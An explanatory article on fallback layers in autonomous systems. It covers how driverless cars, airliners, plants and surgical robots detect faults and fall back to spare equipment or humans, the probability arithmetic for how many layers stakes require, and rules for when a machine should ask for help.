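# Fallback layers and human intervention in autonomous systems

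## What a fallback is and how the layers are arranged

In an autonomous system, a fallback is what the system or a person does when the normal way of doing a task fails or can no longer be trusted. Machines that drive, fly or operate on patients with little continuous human control need fallbacks because they still break down and encounter situations their makers did not foresee. Some fallbacks rely on equipment, such as a second computer or a spare braking circuit. Others rely on people, such as a driver who takes the wheel or a technician who arrives with a tow truck.

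Engineers usually arrange several fallbacks in a chain. Each one is called a layer and acts when the layers before it have failed. A demand is an occasion when a layer has to act. A spare brake may go for years without a demand, which is partly why it is hard to know how good it is. A contingency is a failure or situation that the designers foresaw and planned a response to, such as a burst tyre.

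Every such system also has operating limits, the conditions its makers designed it for, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain". These limits can be very narrow. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A system that leaves its operating limits needs a fallback even if every part is working.

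Most fallback chains aim for a safe state, a condition the system can stay in without causing further harm, though not every task has one. For road vehicles, the industry term is "minimal risk condition", which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The automatic driving that brings the vehicle to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

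SAE International defines "fallback" more narrowly than engineers in general do, as the response of a vehicle's user or automated driving system to a failure or to reaching the system's operating limits. The definition excludes advice from a remote helper and recovery by truck, though both matter to a passenger in a broken-down car.

Fully driverless systems have to manage all this themselves, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. A draft regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending. The United Nations (2026) gave notice of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

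### One failed sensor, followed to the end

In a hypothetical example, a driverless taxi is travelling on a busy motorway with two passengers in the back and nobody in front. Its main forward lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, stops working. Developers have described or tested each of the steps that follow.

**Detecting the fault.** Monitoring software has to detect that the data has stopped. The truck developer Kodiak checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components and processes ten times a second, including the self-driving software, oil level and tyre pressure, according to Parcel and Postal Technology International. Aurora, another truck developer, tested almost exactly the taxi's fault on Texas highways, according to its *Capability spotlight* (2022). One of two operators aboard cut off the data from the front centre lidar. The fault-management software traced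 the problem to that sensor, rated its loss a possible critical safety risk and selected a response. Aurora ran dozens of such tests a day, with faults of varying severity. The tests are good evidence that the software handles faults its engineers thought of injecting, but weaker evidence that it handles other faults.

If detection fails, nothing triggers the later layers. The taxi continues at full speed with part of its view missing and its spare equipment unused. A separate collision-avoidance system might still help. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, lists this kind of system among its backups, and it can slow or stop the car when the main system does not respond.

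A failure is easy to notice when a sensor stops sending data, but harder to notice when every part works and the software misreads the road. Fox News reported in August 2026 that Waymo had recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles after some of its taxis entered closed construction zones on freeways. No computer had broken, so a spare one would not have helped.

**Carrying on with spare equipment.** Once the software has found the fault, the taxi's cameras, radar and remaining lidars compensate for it as well as they can. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can keep doing its task, perhaps in reduced form, after a part has failed. Other parts need spares too. Waymo's cars have a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, a full second braking system and independent power sources for the critical driving systems.

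A backup computer may be able to finish the trip, or it may only be able to stop the car safely. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computing to two independent engines that normally share the work, either of which takes over if the other has a fault. In the company's general description of its cars, the second computer only brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A backup that only has to reach the roadside can be simpler than one that has to finish the trip, which must be nearly as capable as the original.

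Another sensor failure could leave the taxi in the example unable to see ahead, so it should use its remaining sensors to get off the road. If those also fail before it gets there, it can only stop where it is.

To pull over, Aurora's self-driving truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down, looked for a wide enough stretch of shoulder and stopped there. Not every road has a shoulder, and developers differ on whether stopping on one is good enough. Torc, another self-driving truck developer, prefers a truck stop or an exit ramp when the truck can reach one. Draft guidance to the UN rules, as recorded by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, does not prescribe where the vehicle should stop. Its examples range from the nearest parking spot to a halt in the lane.

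Damage can also be too severe for the automated driving system to perform any manoeuvre. SAE International's examples are the loss of backup power after the main supply has failed, and the loss of the system's computing. For such cases a vehicle may have a cruder, separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its own path. The taxi would then be standing in a motorway lane with its passengers inside, and their safety would depend on approaching drivers avoiding it.

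**Asking a remote helper.** If the taxi reaches the shoulder, it can then contact a person elsewhere for remote assistance. That person gives advice, but the taxi still controls its own movement. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. A failed lidar may not be so easy to resolve, but a helper could at least judge whether the taxi is clear of traffic or should move slowly further along.

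Remote driving is different because a distant person steers and brakes the car. Fox News reports that Waymo's remote staff do not do this and do not watch each car continuously.

If the connection drops or no helper is free, the taxi stays where it is. This delays the passengers if the taxi is on a wide shoulder, but prolongs the danger if it is in a live lane.

A company can send a crew to a vehicle that has stopped. Waymo tells riders in a stopped car to stay inside with their seat belts fastened and contact its support staff, who send a roadside team if necessary. In Aurora's tests, an operator who was already aboard took the wheel and merged the truck back into traffic. If no crew comes for a taxi, it remains an obstacle until the police or a towing firm, rather than the company, removes it.

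| Layer | How soon it must act | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Fractions of a second | Later layers get no signal; the car drives on with a gap in its view |
| Spare equipment | At once | The car must stop where it is |
| Pulling over | Seconds to minutes | A cruder function halts the car in its lane |
| Remote helper | Minutes | The car waits |
| Recovery crew | Tens of minutes or more | The car blocks the road until someone else removes it |

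The times are approximate, but they explain the order of the layers. While the taxi is moving, a person miles away cannot take over from its failed computer, so the layers that prevent a crash have to be on board and, with nobody in the driver's seat, automatic. People intervene once the car has stopped and there is time to think. The layers can be arranged differently in a car with a human driver.

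### The SAE levels by who performs the fallback

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The upper levels differ mainly in whether the driver must supervise the feature while it works normally and whether the driver must take over when it does not. Tellis, in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presents these two questions in a flow chart from a project of six carmakers.

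At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road constantly and is the fallback at every moment. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume driving. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At Levels 4 and 5 the system performs the fallback itself and reaches a minimal risk condition without help from anyone in the car. Level 4 has operating limits, while Level 5 can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

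At Level 3, SAE International expects the person to respond to takeover requests and also to notice evident failures, such as a tyre blowing out, whether or not the system gives a warning. Koopman, in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), objects that a failure evident to an engineer may mean nothing to a driver absorbed in a film, and concludes that a car that only meets the Level 3 definition is unlikely to be safe. SAE International describes its document as a way of classifying features, with no requirements in it, so meeting the definition does not guarantee safety.

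A car counts as Level 4 only if its design provides for an automatic fallback whenever the car needs one within its limits. A car that can pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder, but needs a person when there is none, is still at Level 3. *Dynamic driving task fallback*, in the European glossary CCAM Taxonomy, repeats this rule. SAE International also puts a car at Level 3 if it relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback, even though the driver's seat is empty.

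A level also describes what the manufacturer intended. SAE International says that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and that a feature keeps its level even when it performs badly. A passenger can therefore learn from "Level 4" who is supposed to perform the fallback, but not how often the fallback works.

SAE International objects to both words in "fully autonomous", a term companies often use for their Level 4 cars. It reserves "full" for Level 5, and it avoids "autonomous" partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions. Driverless fleets do depend on outside parties, and SAE International's list of fleet operations includes remote assistance, managing emergencies, dealing with the police and repairing the vehicles. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human intervention,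 but people in a control room can still get it moving again afterwards.

Aurora has said that its fault management lays the groundwork for trucks that run without onboard operators, chase vehicles or remote human fallback, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. A truck with a fault would drive itself to a safe stopping place, where the fault could be dealt with. Someone would still have to go to the truck, at least when the fault is a broken part.

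### Tasks without a safe stop

The taxi's chain works because a car can usually stop. Many high-stakes tasks do not allow that, and their backup has to do more.

| Task | If the machine simply stops | Safe state | What the backup has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Often little harm, though a car halted in a fast lane is a hazard | Parked clear of traffic | Control the car for seconds or minutes |
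| Flying an airliner | The aircraft is lost | On the ground, after a landing | Keep flying, possibly for hours, and then land |
| Operating with a surgical robot | The robot does no new damage, but the patient may go on bleeding | A stable patient; a motionless robot is not enough | Stop the bleeding and finish or close the operation by other means |

An airliner cannot stop in midair, so its backup equipment must be good enough for it to finish the flight or at least reach another airport. In surgery, freezing the robot can be the right first response to a fault, but the patient still needs treatment, so someone with the skill to provide it must be close by.

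The design of all these chains rests on two claims that need testing against the record. The first is that a machine working on its own in a high-stakes task needs backup. A sceptic could answer that a sufficiently reliable machine would not, or that extra layers add parts that can themselves fail. The second is that a task needs more backup when a failure can do more harm. The table already complicates this claim, because a full coach and a small airliner may carry the same number of people, yet the coach can get by with less backup since it can stop at the roadside. Neither claim settles whether any of the backup has to be human, and in the taxi, the layers that prevented a crash were all machines.

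## How the stakes set the amount of backup

A short formula links the harm a failure can do to the number of layers a system needs. Suppose a machine runs into trouble f times an hour, where trouble means any fault or situation it cannot handle in the normal way. Behind it stand n layers. Each of them fails on a share p of the demands that reach it, which is its probability of failure on demand. Trouble gets past one layer in a share p of cases, past two in p × p, and past all of them in pⁿ, so

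accidents per hour = f × pⁿ

If a machine runs into trouble once every 1,000 hours and has no backup, it has an accident every 1,000 hours. Adding a fallback layer that fails one time in ten raises that interval to 10,000 hours, and each further layer with the same failure rate multiplies it by ten again.

| Highest acceptable accident rate | Average time between accidents | Layers needed if p = 0.1 | Layers needed if p = 0.01 |
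|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ an hour | 11 years | 2 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | 1,100 years | 4 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour | 114,000 years | 6 | 3 |

Even poor layers that each fail one time in ten can reduce the failure rate a millionfold when six are combined, but only if they fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make the next layer's failure more likely. Layers that share a power supply or a design mistake reduce the rate by less than the table shows.

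An operator can also lower f, for example by keeping a taxi on familiar streets in dry weather. Cutting f tenfold reduces the risk as much as adding one layer with p = 0.1. Conversely, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, warns that faults in a plant's ordinary controls can place more demands on its safety system and so raise the overall risk, even when the safety system is no worse.

The formula also explains why a coach needs less backup than an airliner with the same number of passengers. The coach's spare equipment has to work for less time, so it is less likely to fail. If that lowers p from 0.1 to 0.01, three layers give the same protection as six would at 0.1.

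### When another layer pays for itself

An owner who has no fixed limit to meet can compare costs instead. Let L be the loss from one accident in money, including whatever value the owner or the law puts on a life. With n layers the expected loss is f × pⁿ × L an hour, and one more layer reduces it to f × pⁿ⁺¹ × L. The difference is what the new layer saves, so it pays when

f × pⁿ × (1 − p) × L > hourly cost of the layer

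Suppose the machine from the table can cause a loss of $10 million and each layer costs $1 an hour. The first layer saves $9,000 an hour, the second $900, the third $90 and the fourth $9. A fifth would save only 90 cents, so the owner stops at four. If an accident would cost $100 million, the fifth layer saves $9 an hour and is worth adding, but a sixth would save only 90 cents. A tenfold rise in the loss therefore justifies one more layer when p = 0.1, whereas it takes a hundredfold rise when p = 0.01.

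The backup needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the harm. Guarding against an accident a million times worse takes six more of these layers, which is fewer than one might expect.

The inequality leaves out the harm a layer can itself cause. An emergency brake that fires on a clear road may get the car hit from behind. The harm from such false alarms belongs on the cost side, and it matters more as layers are added. It is probably negligible next to a saving of $9,000 an hour, but a few needless stops could easily cancel a saving of $9. The sceptic's objection that extra layers add parts that can fail is therefore weak against the first layer or two and much stronger against the fifth.

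### Aircraft

Aviation regulators usually sort failures by how bad the result would be and set a limit for each class, rather than doing this calculation in dollars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, explains the method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | What it does | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
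| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100, which requires two more layers if p = 0.1. Failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no probability limit.

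The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ to rough estimates from the 1960s, when the British authority was certifying Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ an hour for all system failures together. Checking that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ an hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built to it have had an acceptable record, but stresses that it is not a target for the accident rate. Europe's regulator has planned to use the same limit for electric air taxis over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

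A manufacturer cannot meet the catastrophic limit by relying on a single part, however reliable. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. It makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would rule them out, but designers cannot use probabilities to argue for that exception. In effect, American rules already require a backup for any part whose loss would kill everyone aboard.

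The FAA's example of two combined failures corresponds to the layer formula with n = 1. If the chance that the backup has already broken unnoticed is 1 in 1,000, the main part may fail at most once in a million flight hours, because 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. If the main part fails ten times as often, the chance of an unnoticed broken backup must be ten times smaller. That chance depends on how often the backup is inspected. A backup that breaks once in 100,000 hours stays within 1 in 1,000 if a person or, preferably, an automatic monitor checks it every 100 hours.

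The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is easy to recognise and the work is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew will do what is necessary, which effectively sets the probability of crew error to zero. Otherwise, the designer has to change the system. The FAA limits the effect of this generous assumption by insisting that crew action must not replace sound design, but the calculated rate for any failure that pilots have to deal with still depends on a crew error probability that nobody has measured.

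### Industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It gives each protective function its own safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The limits below come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Failures per hour, for functions in constant use |
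|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency shut-off valve, which operates only when needed, is graded by its probability of failure per demand, and a function in continuous use, such as steering, by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. A layer with a failure probability of p = 0.1 per demand just misses the lowest grade. For a single system in continuous use, HSE does not accept claims of fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, however good the engineering.

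Maintenance affects the grade as much as manufacture does. If a shut-off valve jams once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it once a year, a jam lasts about half a year before the technician finds it. The chance that the valve is jammed when needed is half a year in 50, or 1 in 100, which is at the edge of SIL 1. Testing it every six months halves that chance and moves the same valve into SIL 2.

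To decide which grade a plant needs, engineers often use layer of protection analysis. They pick one accident and one cause, estimate how often the cause arises, and multiply that rate by the probability that each protection fails. Then they compare the result with the rate the owner will tolerate. If the result is higher, an additional safety system must make up the difference.

In an example from the engineering company ABB, the steam supply controls fail on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. The column ruptures and a fire follows.

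| Event or protection | Factor | Fires per year so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steam control fails | Once in 10 years | 10⁻¹ |
| Three ordinary protections all fail | 0.1 each | 10⁻⁴ |
| Pressure relief valve fails | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Additional safety system fails | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |

The relief valve is enough if the owner accepts one such fire in a million years. To reach 10⁻⁸ a year, the owner has to add a system that fails no more than once in 100 demands, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. In worksheets of this kind, the ordinary protections typically include the strength of the vessel, restricted access to the area, and an operator who answers an alarm. The operator is then counted as a layer with p = 0.1. The steam control is not counted as protection because it has already failed.

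No plant will run long enough to confirm a rate of one fire in 100 million years, so confidence in the figure can only come from confidence in the separate factors and in their independence.

### Cars

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, a hazard can get a lower grade if a person can bring the situation under control. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injuries, how often drivers are in situations where it could cause harm, and controllability, the share of drivers or other people involved who could avoid the harm. These ratings combine into a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

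A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation is graded D if fewer than 90% of drivers could cope with it. The grade drops to C if at least 90% could, and to B if at least 99% could. The driver is in effect a layer that fails with probability p = 0.1 or p = 0.01, so the electronics can be correspondingly less dependable.

Removing the driver also removes most of the credit for a driver's ability to control a fault. A fault rated B in an ordinary car because almost anyone could steer out of it may be rated D in a driverless taxi. The manufacturer then has to build in the protection the driver used to provide. ISO 26262 allows it to do this with layers, because two sufficiently independent parts that each meet the requirements for B can together satisfy D.

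ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when no part is broken, as when the robotaxis drove into closed construction zones.

### Why one very good layer is rarely enough

In theory, a single layer that fails once in a million demands is as good as six that each fail one time in ten, and a machine that runs into trouble only once in a billion hours needs no layers. But nobody could show by testing that they had built either one.

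If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which is about 5% when t = 3/λ. A tester who has watched the machine run for 3/λ hours without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that its true rate is below λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, the test takes 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running day and night. If one machine fails during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 billion hours.

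Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which gives an expected wait of 10¹⁰ hours for the first failure. That is over a million years with one test system and 114 years with 10,000, and budgets rarely allow more than ten systems.

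Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as programmers removed the first few bugs, and assumed that the improvement would continue at the same pace. On that assumption, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

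Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Stricter safety targets require more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) puts the requirement at 844 million failure-free miles for a car twice as safe as a human driver, with a safety factor of two.

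Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive such distances before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo has since nearly reached the smallest of them while carrying public passengers, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or roughly three crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles.

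This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in those cities. It does not show that a single good layer would be enough, because the results come from the whole system, including spare computers and remote staff. The evidence also does not carry over to aviation. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles is 11 million hours, less than a two-hundredth of the time needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour.

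Layers make the problem manageable by replacing one impossible reliability claim with several modest ones. In the FAA's example, a main system that fails once in a million hours and a backup that fails once in 1,000 demands together have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One system fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |
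| The main system fails at most once in a million hours | 3 million hours |
| The backup fails at most once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| A weak layer fails at most once in 10 demands | 29 demands |

A thousand machines can run 3 million hours in about four months. The backup is even easier to test, because testers can stage faults instead of waiting for natural ones. Aurora did this when it cut off its truck's lidar. At 30 staged faults a day, 3,000 demands on the backup take 100 days, though the value of the result depends on how closely the staged faults resemble real ones.

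Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that there are scientific grounds for claiming only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability. A layered design can work with modest levels, provided that the layers fail independently, so that their failure probabilities can be multiplied.

### Independence and uncertain estimates

Butler and Finelli object that testing layers one at a time gives no information about whether they fail together. In their example, several versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate is once in 10 million hours, because the programmers misunderstood the same thing. Engineers who ran the versions for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and would conclude that the system was hundreds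 of times safer than it is. To rule this out by testing, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single layer that had to be as reliable as the whole system.

The objection is correct, but it applies more strongly to some kinds of layer than to others. Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable, if unprovable, to treat the breakdowns of electrically isolated computers as independent, but they do not accept this for design errors in software or hardware. Engineers can inspect equipment for shared causes of failure, such as a cable that feeds both computers, whereas no inspection reliably finds a wrong assumption that two teams of programmers share.

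Regulators therefore rely more on engineering argument than on statistics. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. HSE recommends protections that work on different principles, such as a mechanical relief valve alongside electronic controls, and prefers simple devices to complex ones.

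The numbers that go into the formula are also uncertain. The FAA concedes that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it tolerates a calculated result up to about three times the catastrophic limit. It does not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ alone if experience shows that the failure happens. The American rule on propellers, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, states that at such low probabilities "absolute proof is not possible". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

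Assigning a severity class also takes judgement, and a wrong class changes the limit by a factor of 100. A failure may count as hazardous if it kills one passenger and catastrophic if it kills two, and the number of deaths can depend on the weather or on how fast the crew reacts.

An error in p can be more serious than an error in the loss or the frequency of trouble. If an analyst underestimates either of those by a factor of ten, one more layer with p = 0.1 makes up for it. An error in p compounds because p is multiplied in once for every layer. If the six layers in the first example each fail one time in five instead of one time in ten, the accident rate is 64 times higher than the design target, and bringing it back under 10⁻⁹ an hour takes nine layers.

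## How a machine recognises that it needs help

Every fallback layer waits for a trigger, the signal that it is needed. The layer formula takes this signal for granted. Suppose instead that the machine notices only a share d of its troubles, and that every trouble it misses ends in an accident. Then

accidents per hour = f × [(1 − d) + d × pⁿ]

With d = 0.99 and six layers that each fail one time in ten, the bracket is just over 0.01. With three layers it would be 0.011, so the last three cut accidents by only about 9%. With a perfect trigger, two layers would do as well as these six. The owner of such a system should improve detection before adding a seventh layer.

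### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Input | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis | Voltages, temperatures and regular "still running" signals from the machine's parts | A fault code with a severity | A part that keeps sending plausible but wrong data |
| Check on operating limits | Position, map, weather, speed, notices of road closures | Permission to continue, or an instruction to leave or stay out | A condition that is missing from the map or that the sensors misread |
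| Detection of unfamiliar input | Sensor data, compared with the training data | A novelty score | A new situation made up of familiar objects |
| The model's own uncertainty | The probabilities the model gives to its possible answers | An estimated probability of error | A confident mistake |
| Independent monitor | The machine's position and speed, and its next command | Approval, or a switch to a simpler controller | A danger that the monitor's rules leave out |

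Self-diagnosis works best on parts that fail completely. A watchdog timer, for example, counts down and triggers the backup at zero unless the main computer keeps resetting it, so it detects a frozen program within a fraction of a second. Partial faults are harder to catch. If a knock turns a radar by one degree, the radar places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.75 metres to one side of its true position, roughly half a lane, while every voltage stays normal. Comparing the radar with a camera can reveal a mismatch, but not which of the two is wrong.

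**Checks on operating limits** can keep a machine out of conditions it handles badly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These changes reduced the number of floods the cars had to handle, provided the forecasts and maps were right.

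**Detection of unfamiliar input** usually relies on a neural network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Developers record the lists for the training images and measure how far each new image's list is from them. An image beyond a chosen distance triggers an alert. However, distance from the training data is a poor guide to danger. A lorry painted with a photograph of a forest may score as very unfamiliar but be harmless. A closed motorway lane may be dangerous but trigger no alert, because the network has seen cones, lorries and lane markings thousands of times.

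The model's own uncertainty is a direct signal that it may need help, because it estimates the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Engineers call these estimates calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that image classifiers of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of their outputs corrected much of this on data like the training data. Developers can also train several copies of a model and treat disagreement among them as doubt, but copies that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake.

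### A monitor with a simpler controller

An independent monitor works without the main software's estimate of its own confidence. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a monitor that selects which one to use.

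The monitor's decision depends on the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state the command would put the machine in. If that state is inside the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and its simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 900/12 = 75 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while an obstacle is still at least 78 metres away. The car will then stop before hitting any stationary obstacle that the monitor can see, however badly the complex controller drives. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch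 and the brakes, which are far simpler than the driving software.

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for it. A well-known example is the F-16 fighter's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. When the recovery is about to become impossible, the system flies it without waiting for the pilot, who may be unconscious. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding the ground, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

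This works only if the monitor has the right measurements and the right rule. An obstacle that no sensor detects will not trigger the switch at 78 metres. A rule about collisions will not keep a car out of a closed but empty lane, because an empty lane counts as safe under that rule.

### When asking is worth the cost

A machine that can estimate its own doubt still needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a request. Let p now stand for the probability that the action it is about to take is wrong, L for the loss if it is, and c for the cost of asking, including the delay. Acting alone costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, if the helper always gives the right answer. The machine should therefore ask when

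p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a request for help costs $2 and an error costs $200, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 1%. If an error costs $2 million, the threshold falls to one in a million.

Higher stakes therefore mean more requests for help, even from a machine that has become no worse at its job. How many more depends on how the risk of error varies across its decisions. Suppose that out of 100,000 decisions, 90,000 have a 1 in 10 million chance of error, 9,000 have a 1 in 100,000 chance, 900 have a 1 in 1,000 chance and 100 have a 1 in 20 chance.

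| Loss from an error | Threshold for asking | Requests | Errors still expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| $2 million | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.01 |

At the highest stakes, the machine requests help with one decision in ten. Of these 10,000 requests, 9,000 concern decisions it would get right 99.999% of the time. A person has to answer each request, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that driverless fleets cope poorly when requests exceed staff capacity.

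The rule also works only if the estimates of p are correct near the threshold, which is very hard to check when the stakes are high. A tester needs about 300 error-free decisions rated below 1% to show with 95% confidence that such decisions go wrong less than 1% of the time. For decisions rated below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million, and somebody has to establish the right answer to every one. Pooling easy and hard situations would make the test quicker, but could hide a kind of situation in which the estimates are far off.

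When errors are expensive, overconfidence can cost far more than excessive doubt. If asking for help costs $2 and an error costs $2 million, a machine that puts its chance of error below one in a million will not ask. If the true chance is one in 1,000, it saves $2 but takes on an expected loss of $2,000. Excessive doubt would cost at most the $2 spent on asking.

If a helper is wrong with probability h, and their mistakes cause the same loss L, the machine should ask only when p > c/L + h. A helper who errs once in 1,000 questions raises the one-in-a-million threshold to about one in 1,000. A machine that is more reliable than its helper on some type of question should not ask about it, however much is at stake.

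### From the reject option to robots that ask

C. K. Chow derived the rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, which could reject a smudged letter and leave it to a clerk. Chow later showed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) how errors fall as rejections rise. If the probabilities are correct and the threshold is t, each additional rejection near the threshold prevents t errors on average. At a threshold of 1%, 100 more requests for help prevent one error. At one in a million, preventing one error takes a million more requests, which at $2 each cost $2 million, the same as the error would have cost.

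Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, and language models do not reliably supply them. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that works with poorly calibrated models. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, adds an option for "none of these", and gives each option a confidence value. The robot acts if only one option has a confidence value above a cutoff, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

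The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice scenarios with known right answers. For each scenario, the developers record the model's confidence in the right option. With 400 scenarios and a permitted miss rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 60th lowest of these values. In new scenarios of the same kind, the right option will clear the cutoff at least 85% of the time on average. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but the robot will ask for help more often.

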